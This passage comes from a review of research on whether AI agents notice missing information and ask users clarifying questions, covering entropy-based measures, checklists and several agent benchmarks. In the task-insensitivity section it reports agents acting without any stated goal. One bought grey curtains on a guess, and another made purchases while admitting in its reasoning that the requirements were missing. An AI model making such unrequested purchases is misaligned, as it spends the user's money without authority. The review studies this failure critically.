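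Later questions have less uncertainty left to remove, so researchers often divide the expected gain by the current entropy. The result, called normalised gain, is the share of the remaining uncertainty that a question is expected to remove. A question that halves 16 drafts scores 25%, one that halves eight scores 33%, and one that decides between the last two scores 100%, although each gains one bit. Normalising makes early and late turns easier to compare, but averaging the scores over a conversation gives a lot of weight to the last few questions.

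*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* tested whether normalised gain agrees with human judgement by showing an annotator 200 pairs of questions from games of Twenty Questions. Two models had written the questions from the same history, and the annotator chose the one that would better narrow the possibilities, without seeing the scores. The choice matched the higher normalised gain in 153 pairs (76.5%), well above the 50% expected by chance. However, the result comes from one annotator and leaves out pairs with almost equal scores.

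### What "I don't know" is worth

If the manager can't remember when they wrote the draft, all 16 candidates remain and the realised gain is zero. The possibility of such a reply also lowers the expected gain of the question about the date, from 1 bit to 0.75 if the manager can answer it only three times in four. A question that splits the drafts 5 to 11 and that the manager can always answer would then be better, at 0.90 bits. The agent also learns from "I don't know" that it should look for the date elsewhere, but the entropy over the drafts doesn't measure this.

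A reply that is neither yes nor no can still narrow the candidates. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* uses Twenty Questions games that allow the reply "pass" when neither fits, as when the hidden object is a Christmas tree and the question is whether it is a living thing. Suppose six of 16 candidates would get a yes, six a no and four a pass. A pass leaves four candidates and provides 2 bits of information, while a yes or a no leaves six and provides 1.42 bits.

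A language model gives the replies in these games and can be wrong, so the researchers adjust the candidates' probabilities instead of removing candidates. After a yes or a no, they multiply a candidate's probability by 0.98 if the reply fits it, by 0.02 if the reply contradicts it, and by 0.50 if the question has no clear answer for that candidate. They then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. With these weights, a "yes" to a question that splits 16 candidates evenly provides 0.86 bits of information instead of 1, because the contradicted candidates still have a small chance of being right.

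The results also depend on whether the list of candidates includes the hidden item. One set of games has 111 hidden animals, places, foods and objects and a list of 405 candidates. Another has 200 hidden objects and a list of 188. Unless some of the 200 hidden objects are duplicates, at least 12 are missing from the list. When the hidden object is missing, the entropy can still fall towards zero as the probabilities settle on a wrong candidate.

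The researchers calculate these probabilities after the game, from the questions and replies alone. The entropy therefore measures what a careful reader could conclude from the conversation. An agent that forgot half the replies before answering would get the same figures as one that remembered them all.

### How many facts are enough

Entropy measures progress, but an evaluator may only need to know whether the agent had enough information to answer. As in QuestBench, a set of missing facts is sufficient if learning them would settle the answer, whatever their values. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* uses k for the size of the smallest sufficient set.

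Suppose the agent knows that a hidden animal can swim and that it is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. It can ask about gills, eggs and feathers. This table counts the shark as egg-laying, although some sharks bear live young.

| Animal | Has gills | Lays eggs | Has feathers | Fewest facts that identify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | Yes | Yes | No | 1 (gills) |
| Dolphin | No | No | No | 1 (no eggs) |
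| Penguin | No | Yes | Yes | 1 (feathers) |
| Turtle | No | Yes | No | 3 |

No two of these facts separate all four animals. Gills and eggs don't distinguish the penguin from the turtle, gills and feathers don't distinguish the dolphin from the turtle, and eggs and feathers don't distinguish the shark from the turtle. The smallest sufficient set contains all three facts, so k = 3.

Identifying some animals takes fewer than k facts. If the agent asks about gills and the animal is a shark, one reply is enough. The turtle needs all three facts because each reply excludes only one of the other animals. Feathers alone identify the penguin, so the paper's own version of the example is mistaken in using it as the animal that needs three facts.

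The paper also describes k as the number of questions needed in the worst case, which is not always right. The number k applies to a list of questions fixed in advance, and an agent that chooses each question after hearing the last reply can sometimes manage with fewer. For example, if the shark bore live young, k would still be 3, but an agent could always finish in two questions by asking about eggs first, then about feathers if the animal lays eggs and about gills if it doesn't.

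Final sufficiency measures whether what an agent has learned leaves only one possible answer, regardless of the answer it gives. Suppose the animal is a turtle, and an agent learns that it has no gills and lays eggs. If the agent then answers "turtle", it is correct but lacks final sufficiency, because a penguin would also fit. If another agent learns all three facts and answers "penguin", it has final sufficiency but is wrong. The review of successes in EgoUseBench applied much the same test by hand, when the agent selected its item.

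Many problems in the paper's test suite also appear in several versions that have the same opening information but different hidden answers. An agent that always said "turtle" would be right in only one of the four versions of the animal problem. Guessing therefore succeeds less often, and one can use final sufficiency to identify the remaining lucky guesses.

Final sufficiency is the same for an agent that found two of three necessary facts as for one that found none. The paper therefore also reports coverage, the share of the necessary facts that the agent obtained, and correctness, the share of its questions that asked for a necessary fact. HiL-Bench, another test of agents that can ask for help, uses two similar measures, question recall and question precision.

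Coverage is harder to interpret when any one of several facts would be enough to determine the answer. For example, an agent might be able to identify the manager's email from either the client's name or the date of the next meeting. If the answer key contains only the name, an agent that asks for the date has zero coverage even though it knows everything it needs. The paper avoids this in its logic problems by forbidding questions about the alternative facts. A real user's instructions have no such rule and seldom come with a complete list of which facts determine the answer.

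### When nobody can list the candidates

If the manager asks for a report that "looks more professional", nobody can list all the reports that would satisfy the request, so there is no candidate set to count. Researchers have tried to estimate information gain from the text of the conversation instead.

In *GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025), a language model had to identify a hidden everyday object by asking another model up to 50 questions. The questions could take almost any form, and the guesser had no list of objects. The researchers ran 858 games in each condition, one for each object, and compared two ways of estimating how much the guesser learned from each reply.

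In the belief-based method, another language model reads each question and reply and scores the properties that the reply supports or contradicts, from −1 to 1. For "It's shiny and metallic", it might give metal 0.9, steel 0.7 and aluminium 0.6. A property's initial weight is e raised to the power of its score, and rescaling the weights gives 39% for metal, 32% for steel and 29% for aluminium. Later replies adjust these shares. The information gain of a reply is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the shares have moved:

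gain = Σ new share × log(new share ÷ old share)

This gain is never negative. When the manager ruled out the draft that the agent was 90% sure of, the entropy calculation gave −2.52 bits, but this formula would give +3.32 bits.

The shares are not probabilities of what the object is, since a steel pan is both metal and steel, yet the two properties must split the same total. The formulas also give much larger gains to replies that mention a new property. The new property adds its own weight to the old properties' combined weight of 1, and the calculation sets its old share at one in a trillion. If the next reply in the example only supported "metal" again, with a score of 0.9, the gain would be about 0.14 bits. If it introduced "kitchen tool" with a score of 0.5, the gain would be about 24 bits, which in a real candidate set would be enough to single out one object among about 16 million.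 The method may therefore measure how many new properties come up more than how far the possibilities narrow, and an agent that asks poor questions could score well if the answerer is talkative.

The other method relies on ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts such as "a knife is used for cutting". A program finds the properties in ConceptNet whose wording is closest in meaning to the reply, then keeps only the objects that have at least one of them. If 1,000 objects shrink to 125, the gain is log₂(1,000 ÷ 125) = 3 bits. This method counts actual candidates, but its accuracy depends on the database. If ConceptNet doesn't record that an abacus has beads, a reply about beads may wrongly eliminate the abacus, and every later reply will still seem to bring progress. The program also matches only the reply, not the question, so it can't use a bare "no" to "Is it metal?", and about 94%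 of the questions in the standard games were yes-or-no questions.

Hutson and colleagues tested the methods by comparing the average gain per question with the length of the game. For Llama 3.3 70B, games with more informative questions tended to be shorter, with a correlation of −0.63 for the belief-based method and −0.21 for ConceptNet (a table in the paper gives −0.25). In a separate statistical model, questions that were one standard deviation more informative were associated with games 43% shorter when information was measured by the belief-based method and 19% shorter when it was measured by ConceptNet.

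The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem because the average gain is the total gain divided by the number of questions. If every game required about the same total, long games would have low averages even if the measure had nothing to do with question quality. This may help explain the stronger correlations of −0.90 and −0.95 in 160 games played by four people, two of whom wrote the paper.

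Changes to the guesser's instructions give better evidence that the measure is useful for finding weaknesses, even if its bits can't be taken literally. The belief-based gain dropped when Llama asked several questions of the same type in a row, such as whether the object was made in Ohio, then New York, then Germany. When the researchers forbade consecutive questions of the same type, Llama's success rate rose from 39.4% to 80.0%. The measure also rated open questions like "What is it made of?" above yes-or-no questions, and requiring open questions raised success to 97.4%. Part of the second improvement came from the answerer, though, because an open question lets it decide how much to reveal.

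### Measuring progress with text embeddings

A text embedding represents a passage's meaning as a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing, 2026) uses embeddings to estimate how much new and relevant information a conversation contains. The method doesn't require a candidate list or a second language model as judge.

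Their program splits each answer into sentences and converts each sentence into an embedding, which acts as a direction in a space of meanings. It starts with equal uncertainty in every direction. Each sentence reduces the uncertainty in its own direction, and sentences closer in meaning to the user's question reduce it more. The gain of a turn is half the logarithm of the ratio between the volume of uncertainty before and after it:

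gain = ½ log(det Σ before ÷ det Σ after)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes the spread of uncertainty in all directions, and its determinant measures the overall volume of that uncertainty. In the simplest setting, a fully relevant sentence halves the variance in one direction and adds 0.5 bits of information. Repeating the sentence once adds 0.29 bits, and repeating it again adds 0.21. A relevant sentence in an unrelated direction would again add 0.5 bits.

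This discount for repetition works in practice. When He and colleagues added irrelevant text to answers, the score changed by only 0.03. Redundant text changed it by 0.11, while new and relevant text raised it by 5.70. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that people have compared in pairs, people preferred the higher-scoring conversation in 84% of cases. Adding up the similarity between answers and their context matched people's preferences only 44.5% of the time, so accounting for repetition seems to matter.

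The method measures what an agent tells the user, but an evaluator of underspecified tasks needs to measure what the user tells the agent. One could score the user's replies instead, but He and colleagues did not test this. Such a measure would also have trouble distinguishing replies that differ only in a small detail, even when that detail decides the task. If the agent asks "Which client?", "Send it to Northgate" and the name of the manager's other client are equally relevant replies, so both would probably earn similar scores, even if one was a slip of the tongue.

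The method doesn't check facts either, so a false statement that is new and on topic can still count as progress. With some settings it scored an accurate answer higher than a version with factual errors in 85% to 93% of comparisons, but the result depended heavily on how strictly the program filtered for relevance. The score also has no natural end point, unlike a candidate set, which is complete when only one candidate remains. It can show that the conversation is still producing new information, but not that the agent has enough.

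### Checklists of required questions

A simpler option is to list what the agent should find out and tick off each item as it does. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) does this for programming tasks. GPT-4o made three incomplete or ambiguous versions of each of 750 clear problems by removing the goal, removing technical requirements or replacing a precise term with a vague one. Each of the 2,250 versions has a list of the information needed to resolve it. A scripted user answers questions about the listed items, so every agent gets the same answer to the same question.

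The items do seem to matter. In a separate check, GPT-4o solved 89% of problems with the clarifications and only 9% without them.

Li and colleagues report the share of the user's main intentions that an agent's questions cover, the share of missing requirements it recovers, and the average turn in which it recovers them. The average turn has an obvious weakness, because it leaves out the requirements that the agent never recovers. They therefore add a combined score in which each recovered requirement counts for 1 ÷ log₂(turn + 1). A requirement recovered in the first turn earns 1 point, in the second 0.63 and in the third 0.5, while an unrecovered one earns nothing. The total is divided by the number of missing requirements. For a task with three missing requirements, two agents might compare as follows:

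| Agent | Turns in which it recovers a requirement | Share recovered | Average turn | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops early | 1 and 2 | 67% | 1.5 | 0.54 |
| Continues | 1, 2 and 3 | 100% | 2.0 | 0.71 |

Judged by average turn, the agent that stops early looks more efficient, but it has learned less. The same happens in the published results, where CodeLlama-70B took 1.60 turns on average and recovered 39% of the missing requirements, while Claude Opus 4.1 took 1.90 turns and recovered 93%. The combined score is higher for Opus, at 0.61 against 0.28. These published scores are approximate because they apply the discount to the average turn instead of to each requirement, which tends to make them slightly too low.

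Counting turns also rewards agents for putting many questions into one message. GPT5-Coder, which had the best combined score (0.72), tended to do this. An agent that asks six questions at once can finish in one turn, but the user still has to answer all six.

Another result suggests that the checklists were not applied consistently. All 11 agents covered fewer of the user's main intentions over a whole conversation than in a single opening message, and GPT5-Coder's coverage fell from 87% to 53%. Further turns can only add to what an agent has covered, so the two settings must differ in something besides length, such as the instructions, the lists or the marking. Scores from the two settings therefore shouldn't be compared directly.

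Checklists are easy to understand and don't require probabilities, but they depend on the author foreseeing every useful question. They normally give each item equal weight, although one reply may rule out far more possibilities than another. They can also penalise an agent for getting the information it needs with fewer questions. If the checklist for the sales report contains the client and the draft, an agent might open the folder, see that each draft names its client, and ask only "Which draft?" It would then know which email to send, but its questions would have covered only half the list.

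## Do agents notice that information is missing, and do they ask for it?

Before an agent can ask which client should get the sales report, it has to notice that there are two possible clients. It then has to ask instead of guessing, ask about something that matters, and act correctly on the reply. Recent tests measure these steps separately. In most of them, agents that were free to ask seldom did, even when only the user could provide the answer.

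### Searching when only the user knows

*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), first released in October 2025, tested web search agents on 210 questions. Each question describes only what an obscure target and a popular distractor have in common. One asks for a team sport in which players take turns to hit a projectile at over 100 mph while the other side spreads out to intercept it. The answer is Hornussen, a Swiss sport, and the distractor is baseball. The facts that distinguish Hornussen, such as the plastic puck and the wooden boards that defenders swing at it, are in a text that only a simulated user can see.

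The agent has ten rounds, and in each it can search the web, ask the user a yes-or-no question, or give its answer. The user replies "yes", "no" or "I don't know". To check that the test questions couldn't be answered without the user's help, the researchers read the first five pages of Google results for each one, and rewrote any that at least two of three strong models could answer without asking.

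GPT-5 had the best score of the 17 models, at 13.73%. When the researchers supplied the hidden facts, GPT-5 scored 67.88% and o3 scored 71.50%, the highest of any model. The researchers also ran eight of the models with only one of the two tools. These are five of them:

| Model | No tools | Search only | Questions only | Search and questions | Hidden facts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.6% | 9.5% | 25.2% | 13.7% | 67.9% |
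| o3 | 5.2% | 8.8% | 12.9% | 10.0% | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.9% | 7.3% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 3.1% | 8.3% | 15.2% | 11.7% | 65.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 2.4% | 6.7% | 14.3% | 7.1% | 64.8% |

Searching alone helped very little, as the researchers intended. More surprisingly, seven of the eight models scored higher with questions alone than with both tools, and GPT-4o scored the same. Agents seem to have searched instead of asking. GLM-4.5, for example, asked a question in only 0.25% of its rounds when it could also search. Searches also use up rounds, but this is a less likely explanation because GPT-5 used only 4.3 of its ten rounds on average.

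The agents asked few questions even though they were told that their first understanding was probably incomplete and that they must identify everything missing before they answered. On a sample of 50 questions, raising the limit from five rounds to 20 increased the average number of questions asked only from 1.14 to 1.90 for GPT-5 and from 0.16 to 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI Deep Research and Doubao Deep Search, two commercial products with more elaborate harnesses, did no better, scoring 6.67% and 10.0% respectively.

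All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Tao and colleagues tested models from early 2026 on DiscoBench, a related set of 211 problems that they wrote mainly in Chinese. Each problem needs a chain of searches, and the ambiguity often appears only partway through. One problem starts from a game by the studio Pathea Games that "won an award", then asks about the publisher of the game's predecessor, and then about another of that publisher's games. Two Pathea games have won awards, *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*, and an agent that picks the wrong one can carry on searching without any sign of a mistake. Another problem refers to a city with one of the top three beer festivals, which could be Munich if the ranking covers the world or Harbin if it covers China.

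When models got no hint that a problem might be ambiguous, the best one, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, solved 43.1% of the problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 40.8%, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 39.8%. Gemini's score rose to 81.0% on versions without the ambiguity, so searching was not the main difficulty.

Tao and colleagues then compared what agents did at 146 ambiguous points that nine of the models had all reached:

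| What the agent did | Average share of points it got past |
|---|---|
| Searched at most three times, then guessed | 56.5% |
| Searched more than three times, then guessed | 51.9% |
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |

These differences compound when a problem has several ambiguous points. If there are three and the agent's chances at each are independent, an agent that guesses early would get all three right about 18% of the time (0.565³), compared with about 81% (0.934³) for one that asks.

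More searching can't settle which game the user had in mind, because both games fit the description equally well. This explains why long searches were no better than quick guesses, but not why they were slightly worse. Searching itself may not be the cause, because agents probably search longest at the hardest points, and MiniMax M2.7 did a little better after long searches. The advantage of asking could be inflated in a similar way if agents ask where the ambiguity is easiest to see. But that advantage was at least 29 points for every model, which is a lot for such a bias to explain.

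### Noticing a gap and acting anyway

An agent that doesn't ask may not have noticed that anything was missing. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured whether agents notice missing information in software repair. They had GPT-4o shorten 500 real bug reports and feature requests that human reviewers had judged complete, leaving out details such as code snippets and error messages. An agent received either the full or the short version and could ask questions. Ideally, it would ask about every short version and no full one.

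The researchers varied how strongly they encouraged questions in the instructions, from telling the agent it could ask if anything was unclear to telling it that asking was critical to success.

| Model | Mild: short versions with no question | Mild: full versions with a question | Strong: short versions with no question | Strong: full versions with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
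| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both counts, and its overall accuracy rose from 74% to 89%. Llama asked about nearly everything once the instructions pushed it to, while Qwen never asked. For most models, stronger wording changed how often they asked more than how well they told complete reports from incomplete ones. The measure covers only the first three turns, so an agent that studied the code first and asked later would count as having missed the gap.

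A reminder also had mixed effects in DiscoBench. When the instructions mentioned possible ambiguity, the average detection score rose from 45.3% to 64.9%. This is an F1 score, which combines the share of gaps an agent catches with the share of its questions that were needed. The share of problems solved rose less, from 28.6% to 33.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 12 points, but Claude Opus 4.7 lost one.

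*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could often tell ambiguous questions from clear ones when asked to label them. But when the same models simply had to answer, they rarely asked for clarification.

The most extreme version of this test removes the task description altogether. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) stopped agents partway through simulated household chores (ALFWorld), school science experiments (ScienceWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). They replaced the description with "xxxx" and left everything else unchanged, including the record of earlier actions. They instructed the agents to think first and then either act or ask the user a question. Each model gave ten responses in each of 400 such situations.

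| Model | Acted: household chores | Acted: science experiments | Acted: online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |

Most of the remaining responses requested the task. The science environment has a built-in command that displays the task, and Liu and colleagues count using it as asking, which makes the two strongest models look like an exception there. Across the five models, that command accounts for about 93% of the requests in the science environment. So agents were more willing to look the task up than to ask the user.

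Acting without a task can be reasonable. If an agent has just picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe, the record suggests that the phone belongs in the safe, and opening the door does no harm. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of its responses when the household record suggested a next step like this, compared with 28.9% when an object or destination was still undecided. Buying something is harder to justify. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that nobody had stated the goal, reasoned that it must have wanted grey curtains because it had just clicked on "grey", and bought them.

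DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted in 960 of its 1,000 shopping responses, and in 920 of these it acknowledged in its reasoning that the requirements were missing. Another model reviewed the responses and classified all 920 actions as depending on details that the agent didn't have. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged the missing requirements in less than 3% of its actions, but its visible reasoning was typically only about 100 characters long, so most of its reasoning may have been hidden.

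### Asking about the wrong thing

Agents that ask questions can still learn nothing useful. In *InteractComp*, GPT-4o-mini asked a question in 74% of its rounds and scored 7.1%, about the same as GLM-4.5, which almost never asked. In one failed attempt at the Hornussen question, the agent asked the user four questions and searched three times, but it explored only features of hockey and answered "Ice Hockey" with 75% confidence.

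Deng and colleagues sorted the failures of three models by cause. In 70.5% of its failures, GPT-5 answered after asking hardly any questions. In 87.8% of its failures, Claude Sonnet 4 "interacted and searched" but settled on the wrong candidate. The researchers concluded that GPT-5 mainly fails to ask and Claude Sonnet 4 mainly asks badly. The conclusion about Claude Sonnet 4 is doubtful because it asked fewer questions than GPT-5, averaging less than one per problem, so in many of its failures it must have searched without asking anything.

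DiscoBench gives a cleaner separation because it scores an agent's questions only at the points where it asks. Qwen3.6-Max asked 0.07 questions per problem, and 94.7% of the time it asked about the right thing. MiniMax M2.7 asked nearly nine times as often and asked about the right thing 78.6% of the time. Its questions led it past the ambiguous point in 60.7% of cases, compared with 89.5% for Qwen. A model that asks very rarely may be asking only in the easiest cases, so Qwen's figures don't show that it would do as well if it asked more.

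*iPrefBench* (2026) tests agents that operate mobile phones. Nearly all of their questions were specific and easy to answer, and the paper concludes that the bottleneck is whether agents ask. But a clear question can still be about something irrelevant. The agents also sometimes asked the user to choose a colour or a seat without listing the options, although these were on the screen.

In software repair, the models that asked the best questions explored the code first. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required models to ask questions, the two Claude Sonnet models looked through the code and then asked what behaviour the user wanted, which they couldn't learn from the code. DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen 3 Coder asked straight away, often about things they could have read in the files. DeepSeek also asked about technical details that the user didn't know. Claude Sonnet 4 obtained almost as much new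 information as Qwen with a third fewer questions (4.0 versus 6.0 per task), judging by how far the user's replies moved a text embedding of what the agent knew.

The number of questions an agent asks is also a poor guide to their value in longer research tasks. *IDRBench* (2026) has agents write research reports and lets them consult the user along the way. Grok 4.1 Fast gained about eight points from an average of 1.08 exchanges, while some models that consulted the user more often gained less.

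### Having the information and still failing

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 web tasks such as comparing products or sending a job offer. Each task came in its original wording and in four versions rewritten by another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, in the role of an expert, an older adult, a young adult or a person with a deadline. The agent could ask up to five questions, which GPT-5.6 Terra answered in the same role. An agent given a rewritten version never saw the original instruction, but its score was the share of the original requirements that it met.

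Average scores fell from 0.689 with the original wording to 0.441 with the rewritten requests. Every model lost between 28% and 45% of its score. Average scores were lowest on requests from older users (0.402) and highest on those from experts (0.504).

Few agents asked for information the user had left out. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked at least one question in 23.0% of its runs with rewritten requests and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. These two models also asked most often on tasks that required an action, in about half of their runs, which fits a tendency among some of the newest models to check before they act.

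Of the 609 questions the nine models asked, 24% concerned a requirement the user had omitted, 53% concerned something the user had already said, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. Repeating what the user said can be useful, since some users had asked to review the work before the agent submitted it, and agents mostly asked these users for confirmation. GPT-6 Astra asked the most questions, but only 15% of them concerned an omitted requirement.

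Better questions would have addressed only part of the problem. Li and colleagues looked at the 1,230 runs that scored lower with a rewritten request than the same model had scored with the original, and assigned each a main cause:

| Main cause | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent acted on what the user had said but got at least one requirement wrong | 59.9% |
| The agent missed only requirements that the user never mentioned | 17.1% |
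| The agent stopped before the last step because the user had asked it to | 11.2% |
| The agent stopped before the last step by itself | 9.7% |
| The agent ignored something the user had said | 2.1% |

The 59.9% includes misreadings as well as mistakes in carrying out the work. A run falls into this group if the user mentioned a requirement loosely and the agent misread it, even though a question might have prevented the error. A language model also judged what each user had mentioned, and human annotators agreed with the model less reliably on this than on whether the agent had met a requirement. The figure is good evidence that omissions were not the main cause, but it doesn't show that clarification would have been useless in those runs.

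Some of the fall in scores wasn't the agents' fault. One older user turned a request about three named businesses into a request for a gym nearby. Kimi K3 found a suitable gym but failed every original requirement. In another case, an agent drafted an offer and waited, as the user wanted, but failed a check for whether it had sent the offer.

Software agents also did worse than they did with full reports, even after getting the details they needed. When required to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score on the full reports, Claude Sonnet 3.5 about 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 54%. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked where the faulty files were, then searched the code for them even after getting the answer. It solved 52% of the tasks in which it had asked for file locations and 55% of the others, though the two groups may have contained different sorts of task.

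### When forcing an agent to ask helps

If agents do badly because they don't ask, one can simply make them ask. Four studies have done this, with very different results.

| Test | What the agent had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *InteractComp* | GPT-5 had to ask at least eight questions | Rose from 20% to 40% |
| *Ambig-SWE* | Six models had to question the user | All improved, by up to 74% over their scores without a user |
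| *FinInteract* | GPT-5 had to ask four questions | Fell from 20.2% to 1.5% |
| *PersonaCUABench* | GPT-6 Astra had to ask at least one question before acting | Went from 0.434 to 0.421 |

The *InteractComp* result is less dramatic than it looks, since GPT-5 gained ten correct answers on the sample of 50 questions. It reached 40% only when it asked 9.4 questions on average, and scored 24% with 4.4, 20% with 6.1 and 32% with 8.3. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 8% to at most 18%, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 8% to between 2% and 6%, although it asked the most questions. Even GPT-5 remained far below the 68% it scored on the full set when given the hidden facts, so it still failed to ask about many of the features that mattered.

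In *PersonaCUABench*, the rule made GPT-6 Astra ask a question in 100% of its runs on rewritten requests, up from 38%, and each run took about nine more steps. Its score dropped slightly, but the change is small enough to be due to chance. On action tasks with the original, complete wording, however, the score fell from 0.583 to 0.472, because five tasks went from success to failure and only one went from failure to success.

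Part of the difference comes from how much the agent needed to learn. Every *InteractComp* question deliberately leaves out the decisive facts, and once the agent has them, it only has to give an answer of a word or two. On information tasks in *PersonaCUABench*, users stated about three quarters of the requirements, either in their opening request or in reply to a question. Most of the losses arose after that, over dozens of steps on websites, and even a perfect question could not have prevented many of them.

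The simulated users also replied differently. Those in *InteractComp* and *Ambig-SWE* answered only from a fixed text and said they didn't know when it held no answer. Those in *PersonaCUABench* could improvise in character, and 78% of their replies to agents added details that were not in the task. This was usually harmless, but 9% of the replies contradicted the task. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four runs failed. The run with the original wording, in which the agent didn't ask, succeeded. In the forced experiment, the five tasks that went from success to failure failed because the user added a condition like this and the agent followed it.

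The number of questions may also matter. Li and colleagues required at least one question and allowed up to five, and GPT-6 Astra asked 2.4 on average. In *InteractComp*, GPT-5 gained little or nothing until it had asked about eight questions. It may have needed more because *InteractComp* allowed only yes-or-no answers, but the two experiments still conflict less than their main results suggest.

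These differences don't fully explain the result in *FinInteract* (2026), which also uses yes-or-no questions, but about finance. GPT-5 scored 95.4% when the researchers resolved the ambiguity for it, so the missing information clearly mattered. The paper concludes that the model can't obtain that information itself. But GPT-5 scored 20.2% when it could decide how much to ask, and having to ask more questions shouldn't by itself remove that ability. The rule requiring extra questions probably changed the model's behaviour in some other way, perhaps by leading it to ask about details that didn't help.

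Forcing an agent to ask questions is useful as an experiment because it can reveal an ability the agent doesn't use, as with GPT-5 on *InteractComp*. It is a poor policy because it doesn't help a model that can't ask good questions, and when the instructions are already complete, it gives the user a chance to introduce mistakes.

### Why agents rarely ask

Some causes have direct experimental support. The software and search tests show that instructions matter. The harness matters too, since the same models asked two to three times as often in one AM-Bench harness as in the others. More reasoning also helped in one test. When Tao and colleagues raised Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro's reasoning effort from medium to high, the share of ambiguous points it recognised rose from 37.2% to 47.3%.

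*Knowing but Not Showing* also found that models asked for clarification less often when they were given retrieved documents, whether or not the question was ambiguous. This happened even though the documents sometimes helped the models recognise ambiguity when they had to label it. The finding fits the *InteractComp* result that agents did better without a search tool. Search results give an agent something to answer with, even if they don't show which answer the user wants.

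The household chores suggest a similar effect, because agents asked less when the record of past actions pointed to an obvious next step. This evidence is weaker because Liu and colleagues compared situations that arose naturally instead of adding or removing the cues themselves. Long conversations may also discourage questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an earlier test in which ten models asked too few questions, and this problem got worse as the dialogue went on.

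Deng and colleagues blame overconfidence for agents' failure to ask for missing information. In *InteractComp*, GPT-5's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 69 percentage points on average. But the size of this gap doesn't predict very well how often an agent asks. o3 had a smaller gap, 42 points, yet asked only about 0.4 questions per problem, compared with 1.3 for GPT-5. Agents may therefore also answer without asking when they are unsure.

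Explanations based on training are more speculative. Deng and colleagues suggest that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, may have trained them to avoid expressing uncertainty. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that rewards only finishing the task. Neither group compared models trained in different ways.

Liu and colleagues examined training directly by fine-tuning seven models on recordings of agents at work, in which the task description was always complete. A model can learn to predict the next recorded action by checking the task or by doing whatever the situation suggests, and ordinary training rewards both equally. As training went on, the models' attention (the weight their internal calculations give to each part of the input) generally shifted from the words of the task to the latest observation. When the researchers swapped in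 a new task that made the recorded action wrong, models trained for longer repeated that action more often in most settings. One model correctly restated that two phones belonged in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

To counter this, they changed the training so that a model's predictions had to keep depending on the task. For each recorded response, they calculated how poorly the model predicted it under a similar but wrong task, relative to the right one:

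ratio = prediction loss with the wrong task ÷ prediction loss with the right task

A high ratio means the model assigns the response a much lower probability when the task is wrong. The new method adds a penalty whenever the ratio falls below its value at the start of training. With this penalty, Qwen3-8B repeated unsuitable actions less often, and its average success rate on unfamiliar types of task rose from 42.5% to 47.6%.

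These experiments suggest that fine-tuning on recordings can weaken an agent's reliance on its instructions. They don't show that it makes agents ask fewer questions, because Liu and colleagues measured asking only in existing models and did not repeat the "xxxx" test before and after training. They also don't show how GPT-5.6 Sol came to act without a task, since its training data and methods may be quite different.

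## Why do agents that ask questions still fail to find the answer?

An agent that asks the manager about the sales report can still send the wrong email. It may assume only the client is unclear and never ask about the draft. It may ask about the subject line, which hardly matters, or ask which of Northgate's offices should get the report before it knows the report is for Northgate. It may stop after one reply. It may also learn that the client is Northgate and still attach a draft written for the other company.

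These errors are easier to tell apart in puzzles and games than in office work, because in puzzles and games researchers know exactly which facts the agent needs. Newer models have replaced the 2024 and 2025 models used in most tests so far, so the kinds of error those tests reveal matter more than the exact scores.

### When only one fact is missing

Li and colleagues tested the simplest case in *QuestBench*, where a single fact is missing. The logic problems give rules about an imaginary person, such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", along with a few facts about her. The model must work out whether she has some other trait, such as being pleasant, and can choose from about 38 attributes to ask about. In the planning problems, the model knows where only some of the blocks in a stack are, and it chooses which position to check to find the shortest way to rearrange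 them.

The best models chose correctly in over 90% of the school mathematics problems, but in only 49.9% of the logic problems (o1-preview) and 47.3% of the planning problems (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking). A simple program that searched up to ten steps deep chose correctly in 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning problems.

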